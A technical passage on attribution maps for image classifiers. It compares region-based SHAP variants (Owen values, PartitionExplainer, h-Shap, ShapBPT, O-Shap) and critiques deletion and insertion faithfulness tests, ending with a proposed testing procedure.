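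## Scoring regions instead of single pixels

SHAP can treat regions as the players from the start, instead of computing a pixel map and then smoothing it. Removing a region removes all its pixels together, and the Shapley formula divides the score among a few dozen regions instead of tens of thousands of pixels.

Single pixels suit SHAP poorly because removing one rarely changes the score much. If one pixel of a horse's flank turns grey, the pixels around it still show a brown flank. A score difference of 0.8 spread over the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph averages 0.000016 per pixel, and sampling error can easily exceed that. Greying out the horse's whole head changes the score enough to measure. Scoring regions also takes far less computation. For 50 regions, Kernel SHAP draws 2,148 subsets by default, or about 43 per region, compared with about two per pixel when it scores pixels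 individually.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, go further and argue that the dummy condition is wrong for images because it gives zero to pixels that matter only as a group. This is a mistake, because the condition gives zero only to a pixel that never changes the score, whichever pixels are already visible. If every pixel in a group were like that, one could uncover the whole group pixel by pixel without changing the score, so the group wouldn't matter either. The practical case for scoring regions doesn't depend on their argument.

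### Superpixels

A superpixel is a patch of adjacent pixels with similar colours. SLIC, a common algorithm for finding superpixels, clusters pixels by colour and position. DIANNA, a Python library of explanation methods, runs Kernel SHAP on SLIC segments, so each segment is one player.

Software must then expand the one number per superpixel into an image-sized map. DEEL-AI's *Kernel Shap* gives every pixel in a superpixel the same coefficient. If a superpixel of 1,000 pixels has a share of 0.2 and each pixel displays 0.2, the pixels add up to 200 instead of 0.2. Dividing the share by the number of pixels preserves completeness, but it makes a small superpixel look brighter than a large one with the same share. Readers need to know which method a map uses.

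Fixed superpixels also limit what the map can show. If a superpixel covers part of a dark mane and part of a dark fence, taking more samples will not separate the two. A hierarchy avoids this because it lets us split a region further if it turns out to matter.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, shares credit first among groups and then within them. Like the Shapley value, it averages what each pixel adds as the pixels appear one at a time, but only over the orders in which each group finishes appearing before the next one starts. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and pixel $i$ belongs to group $T_j$, which has $t$ pixels. Then

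$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{S\subseteq T_j\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{t\binom{t-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr],$$

where $H$ runs over all sets of other groups and $Q_H$ contains all the pixels of the groups in $H$. The other groups are therefore either completely visible or completely hidden.

With four pixels in two groups, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, the Shapley value uses all 16 subsets. The Owen value excludes $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ because each splits both groups. That leaves 12 subsets and 8 of the 24 possible pixel orders.

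Now let the score be 1 if pixels 1, 2 and 3 are all visible, and 0 otherwise. Pixel 4 does nothing.

| Players | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Groups {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, never split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

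In the second row, the group $\{3,4\}$ comes last in half of the orders, and pixel 3 then completes the set and gets all the credit. In the other half, pixels 1 and 2 complete it equally often. Pixel 3 therefore gets twice as much credit as pixel 1, although the two have the same effect on the classifier's output. In the last row, the software stops at the groups and divides each group's share evenly among its pixels, so pixel 4 gets a quarter of the credit although it contributes nothing. Within a region, this has much the same effect as spatial blur.

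The unused subsets can also affect the Shapley values. If the score of $\{1,3\}$ were 1 instead of 0, the Shapley values would change to $(5/12,\,1/4,\,5/12,\,-1/12)$, while the Owen values would stay the same. But ignoring such subsets has an advantage for photographs, because these subsets show scattered fragments of several objects, on which a classifier's score is least trustworthy.

### PartitionExplainer

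PartitionExplainer is the SHAP library's implementation of this idea, with groups inside groups. SHAP's documentation describes the results as Owen values, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* adds that nested Owen values are sometimes called Winter values. The recursion appears in full in a paper by Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), *ShapBPT*. If a region $T$ splits into $T_1$, which contains pixel $i$, and $T_2$, then

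$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1),$$

where $Q$ is the part of the image outside $T$ that is visible. If $T$ stays whole, each of its pixels gets $\bigl[v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)\bigr]/|T|$.

For an image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the complete image and on a completely masked one.
2. Cut the image in half across its longer side, and run the classifier with each half visible alone.
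3. Choose the region with the largest share and cut it in half the same way. Measure the new halves both with and without the other parts of the image.
4. Repeat until the budget of evaluations runs out, then divide each uncut region's share equally among its pixels.

Cutting every region to depth $d$ takes $\tfrac23(4^d-1)$ evaluations after the first two. Depth 2 takes 10, for a total of 12, as in the four-pixel example. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of regions, so cutting a 256-by-256 image down to single pixels would take 2.9 billion.

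In practice the method stops long before that. SHAP's tutorial *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition* recommends 300 to 500 evaluations. Without adaptive splitting, 500 evaluations would be enough for 16 rectangles of 56 by 56 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph, but not for 32 rectangles. Adaptive splitting makes the rectangles smaller where the shares are large and leaves them bigger elsewhere. A second SHAP tutorial, *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, sets the limit at 5,000 evaluations, although the comment above that line of code gives 500.

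According to SHAP's documentation, if the hierarchy groups correlated features together, the group gets the credit it would have had as a single feature. For images, the default hierarchy divides the picture with straight cuts that ignore its content. Neighbouring pixels usually end up together, but even the first cut may split an object, such as a horse, in two.

The library's image masker controls the replacements. SHAP lists four options:

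- an array of values supplied by the user, such as a grey image;
- `blur(x,y)`, a blur whose size the user sets;
- `inpaint_telea`, an inpainting algorithm;
- `inpaint_ns`, another inpainting algorithm.

The array and the blurred copy of the image are both ordinary baselines, though the blurred copy has the blind spot for smooth areas described earlier. Both inpainting options are classical algorithms that continue nearby colours into the gap, with no learned knowledge of what photographs look like. Unlike a baseline, the filling changes with the visible pixels, but each subset gets only one filling, so inpainting is not full conditional replacement.

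### h-Shap

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, save much more computation by searching only the parts of the image that matter. Their method, h-Shap, cuts the image into four quadrants and treats each as a player. Four players have only 16 subsets, so 16 evaluations give their exact Shapley values. The method drops every quadrant whose Shapley value is at or below a threshold and cuts the others into four again, forming a quadtree, until it reaches a minimum size that the user sets.

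If $k$ of the $n$ smallest squares are relevant, this takes at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ evaluations. In a 256-by-256 image, the limit is 128 evaluations for one relevant pixel and 1,280 for ten.

The saving depends on the classifier giving a score of 1 when at least one part of the image would be enough by itself for a positive result, and 0 otherwise. A test for malaria fits this assumption well, because one infected cell makes the whole blood smear positive. If $k$ pixels are relevant, each then has a Shapley value of $1/k$, and h-Shap finds this value exactly if it continues down to single pixels.

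The method can fail completely when the assumption is false. Suppose a classifier detects a horse only when both its head, in one quadrant, and its legs, in another, are visible. The first cut gives each of these quadrants a share of ½. When h-Shap then divides either quadrant, it masks the rest of the image, including the other body part. The score stays at 0, so every smaller square gets 0 and the search returns nothing. PartitionExplainer avoids this because it also measures each region with the rest of the image visible.

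h-Shap also gives all the squares it keeps the same value per pixel and scales the map to add up to 1, so the map can't show evidence against a class. It isn't complete either, unless the score difference happens to be 1.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on synthetic pictures of crosses among other shapes, on blood smears and on street scenes with green traffic lights. The classifiers were a small convolutional network and two versions of ResNet18, which is also small by later standards. h-Shap's maps matched the marked objects better than those of Deep SHAP, expected gradients and PartitionExplainer, and took a tenth to a hundredth of the time. On the blood smears, the maps failed when the minimum region size was 5 by 5 pixels, because the network can't recognise an infected cell from such a small piece.

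### ShapBPT

Two methods published in February 2026 replace the rectangles with regions that follow the picture. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, keeps PartitionExplainer's recursion and changes only the hierarchy. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{colour range}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

calculated for the merged region, with the squared ranges of the colour channels added together. Two patches of identical sky cost nothing to merge, whereas sky and a dark hull cost a lot. The area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. Explaining the image then means undoing the merges from the top, wherever the shares are large.

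Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the standard partition on ImageNet-S50, a set of ImageNet photographs with the objects outlined. They measured insertion and deletion scores and how well the highest-ranked pixels overlapped the outlined object.

| Images | Model | Number of images | ShapBPT against the standard partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | ResNet50 | 574 | Slightly worse insertion, better deletion and overlap |
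| ImageNet-S50 | Artificial linear model | 574 | Better on every measure at equal budgets |
| ImageNet-S50 | SwinViT | 621 | Better on every measure |
| ImageNet-S50 | ViT-Base16 | 593 | Better |
| MS-COCO | YOLO11s, an object detector | 274 | Better on most measures |
| CelebA faces | Convolutional network | 400 | More precise localisation |
| MVTec hazelnuts | Defect detector | 280 | Better, especially on overlap |

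The range of models is a strength, although the named architectures all date from 2024 or earlier. Rashid and colleagues published most scores as plots, so it is hard to say how large the gains are.

They also ran a user study in which twenty graduate students with some background in machine learning ranked four unlabelled maps for each of four photographs by how much the maps helped them understand the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the standard partition in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the standard partition was highly significant, but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the 5% level. The participants said they liked the crisp, uncluttered look. They could not check what the network relied on, so the study measures preference rather than faithfulness. Rashid and colleagues describe the study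 as small and preliminary.

### O-Shap

O-Shap, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the classifier to build the hierarchy. An edge detector first divides the image into closed segments. The method then runs the classifier on each segment, with the rest of the image set to a mean value, and merges adjacent segments with similar scores. This usually produces four or five levels.

The merging is meant to keep levels consistent, so that if the classifier recognises a dog in a segment, it also recognises one in the larger segment that contains it. Zhou and colleagues give a proof that their merging guarantees this, but the proof assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not hold for a neural network. It also assumes that only segments with similar scores merge, but merging continues until the whole image is one segment, so the dog must eventually merge with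 the grass even if their scores differ.

The experiments cover brain scans, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-S50, CelebA, PASCAL VOC 2012 and a table of census data. The main numerical comparison uses ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50, and higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure | SHAP without segmentation | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.3375 |
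| Share of the map's total on the object | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.5692 |
| Agreement with a bounding box | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4707 |
| F1 | 0.4017 | 0.4109 | 0.4172 |

O-Shap clearly leads only in the first row, and it loses badly on bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the standard partition and with SLIC segments only by showing example maps. They judged O-Shap's maps more accurate, but they gave no scores to support this and ran no user study.

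### Where the edges come from

Region maps look clean partly because all the pixels in an undivided region have the same value, so the map can change only at region borders. ShapBPT takes its possible borders from the colours in the photograph, so it would build the same tree for a network with random weights, although the regions' shares of the attribution would change. O-Shap also takes its first borders from the image, and the network affects only how regions are merged.

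Rashid and colleagues' sensitivity test supports this concern. They used the same ResNet50 with a budget of 100 evaluations on 100 photographs and changed only the merging formula. Leaving out the perimeter reduced the best overlap with the object's outline by 3.78%, while leaving out colour reduced it by 24.40%. A sizeable part of the neat outline therefore depended on the segmentation. Some of that loss may reflect a poorer approximation, since with a bad tree, the budget runs out before the important regions are reached.

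Defenders of ShapBPT can reply that the segmentation only proposes borders, while the classifier's scores decide which regions get credit and which ones the method splits further. The standard partition also imposes borders, and cutting objects along straight lines is hardly more neutral. ShapBPT also improved ResNet50's deletion score, which depends on the network's output and not on an outline of the object.

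Their best evidence is the artificial linear model, whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. Every tree has the same exact answer for this model, with equal shares for the object's pixels and zero for the rest, so any error comes from regions that are still uncut when the budget runs out. ShapBPT came closer to that answer than the standard partition at equal budgets. But Rashid and colleagues overstate the result when they call this experiment "fully unbiased". The correct map follows the outline of an object, and outlines usually follow changes of colour, which ShapBPT uses to decide where to cut. If a network recognised a brown horse by the front half of its body, the correct map would have a border across the horse, where no change of colour would guide the cut.

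A larger budget doesn't always make different groupings produce the same map. In the four-pixel example, the two groupings still gave different maps after every group had been split into single pixels.

A better check would vary the regions more widely while holding the network, photograph, replacement and budget fixed. It could compare the standard rectangles, the same rectangles shifted by half their width, ShapBPT's tree, and a ShapBPT tree built from an unrelated photograph. It would add up each map's shares in a few hand-marked areas, such as the head, the legs and the grass, then repeat the comparison with ten times the budget. If the head's total stays about the same, its importance doesn't depend on the segmentation. If the sharp line between horse and grass appears only with the photograph's own tree, even at the larger budget, it probably comes from the segmentation.

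One can also test a particular border by replacing a narrow strip just inside the horse, then a strip of the same area just outside it. If the map falls from a high value to zero at the border, the first replacement should change the score much more than the second.

Averaging maps over several segmentations would make them less dependent on any one segmentation. Teneggi and colleagues suggest averaging over shifted grids for objects that fall across two quadrants. In the four-pixel example, averaging over all three ways of pairing the pixels gives $(1/3,1/3,1/3,0)$, exactly the Shapley values. For a photograph, averaging over a few grids or colour trees is not guaranteed to give the Shapley values, and it would soften the crisp edges that the students liked.

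## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

The deletion and insertion scores in earlier sections come from tests that, like SHAP, remove pixels and have to put something in their place. The tester chooses this replacement separately from SHAP's own baseline or background, and the choice can determine which attribution map scores best.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests to evaluate maps without relying on people's opinions of what they should highlight. A deletion test replaces an image's pixels one step at a time, from the highest ranked by the map to the lowest, and records the class score after each step. If the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels that the score depends on, the score falls steeply and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced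 and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a steep rise and a large area.

Write $r$ for the replacement image and $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-ranked of the $n$ pixels. The two curves are

$$D(k)=f(r_{T_k},\,x_{\bar T_k}),\qquad I(k)=f(x_{T_k},\,r_{\bar T_k}),$$

and the area is the average height of the curve over all steps from $k=0$ to $k=n$. With photographs, testers remove pixels in batches, for example 5% of the image at a time. The deletion test also goes by the name of pixel flipping, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025).

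Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so the maps $(3,4)$ and $(1,100)$ get the same result. A good score is therefore no evidence that the sizes of the shares are right.

### One image, two winners

The score $f=3x_1+x_2$ is 7 for an image with pixel values $(1,4)$. With a zero baseline, the SHAP shares are $(3,4)$, so SHAP ranks pixel 2 first. The gradient is $(3,1)$, which ranks pixel 1 first. The table shows the deletion curves, with each curve's average height in brackets.

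| Order | Removal sets a pixel to 0 | Removal lowers a pixel by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (pixel 2 first) | 7, 3, 0 (3.33) | 7, 6, 3 (5.33) |
| Gradient (pixel 1 first) | 7, 4, 0 (3.67) | 7, 4, 3 (4.67) |

Lower scores are better, so SHAP does better on the first test and the gradient does better on the second. Neither map contains estimation error, and both tests use the same classifier and image.

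For any linear score with weights $w_i$, the deletion curve is

$$D(k)=f(x)-\sum_{i\in T_k}w_i\,(x_i-r_i).$$

Removing the pixels with the largest $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ first gives the lowest area. SHAP with baseline $b$ gives pixel $i$ the share $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, so its ranking is certain to achieve the lowest area if its baseline equals the test replacement. In the example, SHAP with the baseline $(0,3)$ gives shares of $(3,1)$ and does as well as the gradient in the second test.

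The deletion test also can't measure the importance of pixels that already match its replacement colour. If that colour is black, deleting the black parts of a horse changes nothing, so a map that ranks them highly scores worse, and a SHAP map with a black baseline scores better because it ignores them.

### Eleven replacements on the same network

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement for deleted pixels matters when testing real networks. They first ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet validation images. In all, they tested more than 20,000 explanations, about 14,000 from the ResNet with 11 replacements and 6,000 from a vision transformer with nine.

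The 11 replacements were zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the image's own mean colour, uniform noise, Gaussian noise, pixels shuffled across the whole image, pixels shuffled locally, and two that scramble either the magnitudes or the phases of the image's spatial frequencies. A tester might reasonably choose any of them, but the deletion rankings on both networks changed a great deal depending on which was used. A researcher could therefore promote a favoured method by choosing a replacement that ranks it well.

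Two propositions about linear models explain part of this. The first is that when deleted pixels are replaced with zero, any method that ranks pixels by $w_ix_i$ gets the best deletion score. Such methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (the drop in score when one pixel is removed) and RISE, the mapping method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with their tests. The proposition does not mention SHAP, but with a zero baseline SHAP's shares for a linear model are also exactly $w_ix_i$, so a zero-replacement test favours it too.

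According to the second proposition, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by $w_i$, do best when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. This has a sign error, because the noise averages +0.5 and removing a pixel with a positive weight therefore raises the score. In the two-pixel example, the gradient order gives average scores of 7, 8.5 and 9, while the opposite order gives 7, 7.5 and 9, which is better. The proposition is correct if removal lowers every pixel by the same average amount, as in the right-hand column of the table above. With that correction, the main conclusion still holds that the best map depends on the replacement, even for a linear model.

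### Why insertion looks steadier

For a linear model, the two propositions also apply to insertion, so we would expect insertion rankings to change just as much, but on the ResNet they changed much less. Picard and colleagues think this steadiness is misleading. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement, which is unlike anything in the training set. The methods that do best are therefore the ones that make the image resemble the training images in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement was.

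Researchers measured how far each partly replaced image lay from its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data.

The 80% figure is a good reason for suspicion but doesn't quite prove the explanation. It describes where the area under the curve lies, but the ranking depends on where the methods' curves differ. If the unfamiliar images added the same area for every method, they wouldn't affect the ranking. The vision transformer result is also less clear-cut, since insertion depended more on the replacement for that model than for the ResNet.

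Deletion tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random removal order as a control and concluded that the score falls both because informative pixels are lost and because an image full of isolated holes is strange.

### Removing information and staying realistic

Picard and colleagues propose that a test replacement should remove the information in the pixels and leave an image that the network can handle. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and realism by the same nearest-neighbour distance. None of the existing replacements did well on both, and those that removed more information produced less realistic images. Most of the existing replacements were also not neutral, because the network still confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of the replacement.

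A generative inpainter produces realistic images, but it can put back what the test removed. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, and a faithful map therefore ranks the snow as most important. If the test removes the snow and the inpainter fills the gap with more snow, the network's score for husky hardly changes, and the faithful map does badly on the test. Picard and colleagues also show an example in which a structured mask and a random one lead to almost the same reconstruction, so the two would get similar deletion scores.

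Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, interpret similar evidence in the opposite way. They removed random superpixels and recorded the score for the original class. The score stayed highest when a diffusion model filled the gaps, which they take as a sign that the network's response is reliable. Picard and colleagues would take it as a sign that information remains.

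Each reading fits some images. The freight car whose score collapsed because of grey patches supports Blücher and colleagues, and the husky supports Picard and colleagues. The score after removal cannot distinguish the two cases because it doesn't show whether the network is using the surviving pixels or the inpainted ones.

Picard and colleagues' own solution is to compute a replacement image for each network. They search for an image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the last layer has nothing to work with:

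$$\min_{\varphi}\;\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal F^{-1}(\rho\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns spatial frequencies back into pixels. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$. The magnitudes $\rho$ stay fixed at the dataset's average, which keeps the image somewhat natural. In their measurements, this replacement removed information more efficiently than the others while staying closer to the training data.

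The search may not find the best replacement image, as they acknowledge, and each network needs its own image, so no two networks are tested in quite the same way. The replacement is still one fixed image, so it has the same blind spot as any single baseline. A better trade-off between removal and realism is also only indirect evidence that the resulting rankings are more correct.

### Black patches in breast MRI

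Vision transformers offer a way to remove part of an image without replacing it. They split the image into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Attention masking excludes chosen patches from this exchange, so the rest of the network receives no information from them.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three kinds of pixel replacement in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their vision transformer classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and was right for 57% of the 116 test scans. They did not test SHAP. The table gives deletion areas for some of the attribution methods they did test, and lower is better.

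| Order of removal | Black | Image's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method barely beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so the first few probably disrupted the network wherever they fell.

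Poolpol and colleagues extend this criticism to fixed-intensity replacement in general, but the white patches in their own table separate the methods from random fairly well. They also emphasise that the top two methods change places. Grad-CAM leads with the image's minimum and with white, gradient attention rollout leads with black, and the two tie with attention masking. These differences are all smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the collapse under black masking is much stronger evidence that the replacement matters. (The study's figures for attention masking need some care, because it gives one method a deletion area of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.)

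Attention masking has been recommended as the most principled choice. It avoids invented pixels, but a wider gap between the attribution methods and a random baseline doesn't by itself prove that a test is more accurate. A network trained only on complete scans may also react oddly when patches are missing, and attention masking doesn't work for convolutional networks.

### Symmetric relevance gain

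Blücher and colleagues suggest combining two removal orders instead of looking for a perfect replacement for the removed pixels. One order removes the highest-ranked pixels first, which is the deletion test. The other removes the lowest-ranked first, which should keep the score high for as long as possible. Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area under the second order's score curve minus the area under the first's.

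Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first passes through the same images as an insertion test run backwards, if both use the same replacement. So with $A_I$ and $A_D$ for the insertion and deletion areas, and $R$ for the average area under a random order,

$$\text{SRG}=A_I-A_D=(A_I-R)+(R-A_D).$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and a random pixel ordering scores $R$, the largest possible gain over random is $R$ in a deletion test and $1-R$ in an insertion test. A harsh replacement makes $R$ small, which leaves the deletion test little room to separate good maps from bad ones. A gentle replacement makes $R$ large and limits the insertion test in the same way. $R$ cancels when the two gains are added.

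The test used 100 ImageNet images and 40 set-ups, each combining one of five pixel replacements, one of four superpixel sizes and one of two versions of ResNet50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of six attribution methods and a random control when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, and 23 when the lowest-ranked were replaced first. SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were about the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking.

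SRG is an improvement, but it can't fully solve the problem because it corrects for how strongly a replacement lowers scores in general, not for which pixels the replacement changes most. In the two-pixel example, when removal sets pixels to zero, SRG is +0.33 for the SHAP order and −0.33 for the gradient order. When removal lowers pixels by 1, SRG is −0.67 for the SHAP order and +0.67 for the gradient order.

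Picard and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. With 12 methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations from the ResNet, SRG rankings were about as unstable as those from the separate tests. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had used only replacements that remove little information. That may not fully explain the disagreement, since Blücher and colleagues also filled holes with pieces of random training images, which made the score fall steeply. The two groups also used different methods, which could matter as well.

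A common convention resembles SRG but replaces pixels differently for deletion and insertion. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use zero for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion, as is standard, and then subtract one area from the other. Because the replacements differ, $R$ no longer cancels, and a random order need not score zero.

### When SHAP and the test use the same replacement

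Blücher and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on SHAP. They computed Shapley values for 25 superpixels per image with each of four replacements, then tested each set of values with all four. The table shows, in thousandths, how much lower the SRG was for each combination than when the Shapley values were computed with the same replacement as the test. "Image colour" is one colour drawn from the same photograph, and inpainting is the classical algorithm behind the SHAP library's `inpaint_telea` option.

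| Replacement in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training image | Test: image colour | Test: inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training image | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Image colour | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| Inpainting | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

Using the same method to fill in removed pixels for both the Shapley values and the test gives the best result in three columns and very nearly the best in the other. Whether mean colour or inpainting appears more faithful therefore depends on the test. Mean colour does better by 43.5 when the test uses mean colour, while inpainting does better by 70.1 when the test uses inpainting. In the two neutral tests, mean colour does better by 7.2 and 29.2.

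In every column where the test uses a replacement other than training images, training images do best among the replacements that don't match the test. This modestly supports using real images as backgrounds. Unlike most of the evidence so far, it concerns SHAP itself, although for regions rather than single pixels. The margins over the next-best non-matching replacement are only 0.008 to 0.015, without error bars, on one ResNet50.

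Blücher and colleagues find the overall result reassuring because even badly matched Shapley values beat other kinds of attribution. In the inpainting test, Shapley values scored 0.47 when matched and 0.40 at worst. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score backwards through the network, scored 0.35, and integrated gradients scored 0.23. Part of this lead may come from the test's design, since it removed the same 25 superpixels that were removed to compute the Shapley values. The matching effect of 0.07 is too small to matter when comparing SHAP with integrated gradients, but it could easily decide a comparison between two SHAP backgrounds.

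### Choosing a baseline to please the test

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses baselines to suit the metric used to test its maps. The method is related to integrated gradients, not SHAP, and applies its baselines to a layer inside the network instead of to the pixels. For each image, it draws eight baselines, computes a map from each, and keeps the map that scores best on the chosen metric. It also learns from other images which types of baseline tend to score best on that metric.

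The winners differ from metric to metric. These are the percentages of wins for each type on the same network, a ResNet101:

| Type of baseline | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around the original | 41% | 19% |
| Uniform noise | 26% | 51% |
| Constant | 13% | 4% |
| Training data | 11% | 2% |
| Blur | 9% | 24% |

If the metrics measured the same underlying faithfulness, they should mostly agree on the best baseline. However, the table is weak evidence against any particular baseline, because a baseline type whose maps vary a lot from draw to draw will win more best-of-several comparisons than a steadier type with the same average.

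BEE beat every other method on all eight metrics. On the ResNet101, its basic version had a deletion area of 11.19, compared with 13.18 for the best competitor. But picking the best of eight maps by a score and then reporting that score inevitably produces some gain. If eight maps were equally faithful and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best would still score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Barkan and colleagues' plots necessarily rise as they draw more baselines, because each point keeps the best map found so far.

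BEE's selection can be defended on the grounds that it uses the network's actual responses to the image being explained, so the winning map does identify pixels whose removal lowers the score in that test. Anyone who accepts the deletion score as the definition of faithfulness should want the map that optimises it. Møller and colleagues take this position openly. They train a second network to produce maps that maximise the class probability when only the top-ranked pixels remain and the other pixels are replaced with zeros, blur or noise. They then evaluate it using zeros and blur.

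Their method, Ra-NEM, has the highest average score over four networks, at 0.494, compared with 0.343 for Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based approximation to SHAP. They also provide a counterexample to the instability described above. On a ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients keep the same ranking whether the replacement is noise, zero or blur. But this comparison covers only three methods, and Ra-NEM was trained on all three replacements. Its lead over RISE also shrinks from 0.199 with zero to 0.063 with blur.

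The circularity is in treating the deletion score as evidence that the map is faithful. If deletion defines faithfulness, a map that optimises deletion is faithful by definition, and its high score adds no evidence. A broader definition requires evidence from a test that wasn't used to choose the map. Barkan and colleagues report that their trends held with other test replacements, which is reassuring about black masking in particular. The strongest version of that check would choose the baseline with one replacement and evaluate the map with another.

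### A defensible test

Someone who wants to compare SHAP settings on a given classifier can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. **Choose the test replacements before seeing any results.** Use at least three that differ in kind, such as the mean colour, pieces of random training images and a learned inpainter. At least one should match none of the SHAP settings under comparison. For a vision transformer, add attention masking.
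2. **Test every SHAP setting with every replacement.** Publish the whole grid, as in Blücher and colleagues' table, and base the comparison of two settings on the replacements that neither of them uses.
3. **Hold everything else fixed.** Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, found that SHAP's average SRG on three older networks rose from 6.8% with 50 random samples to 24.0% with several thousand. At the larger number, the formulas of SHAP, LIME, RISE and a fourth method differed by less than two percentage points. A comparison of two software packages at their default settings may therefore measure little except the number of samples.
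4. **Remove patches of the same size and shape for every map.** Rank them by the sum of their signed shares, and repeat the test with a second patch size. Patches that follow an object's outline leave a recognisable silhouette, a form of information leakage that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, discuss.
5. **Use both removal orders with the same replacement.** Report the two areas as well as SRG, because a good SRG can hide a poor result in one direction.
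6. **Include controls.** A random order shows how much of the fall comes from making holes in the image. A blob in the middle and an edge detector show how well one can do without consulting the network.
7. **Show how strange the test images become.** Plot their distance from the training data next to the curves, and give the network's score for an image made entirely of replacement. If two maps differ only where the images are far out of distribution, the difference is weak evidence.
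8. **Separate tuning from testing.** If a test helped to choose the baseline, the noise level or the amount of blur, report the final result on new images and with a replacement that the tuning did not use.
9. **Compare the maps image by image.** Give a confidence interval for the difference, and repeat the calculation with several random seeds.

The procedure needs only 360 classifier runs per image (three SHAP settings, three replacements, two removal orders and 20 steps), a tiny fraction of what Kernel SHAP needs for a single pixel map. Shared software would also help. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, introduces Meta-Rank, an open platform that covers eight methods, six architectures and four datasets. They built it because inconsistent configurations had made earlier results hard to compare.

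If one SHAP setting scores best with all the neutral replacements, it ranks the pixels better than the other settings for that classifier and those images. It is then worth checking further with tests that don't depend on a replacement in the same way, such as images for which the correct attribution is known. If the best setting changes with the replacement, the full grid is the result to report, because averaging over its columns would hide the disagreement.

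## Whether cleaner-looking maps are more faithful

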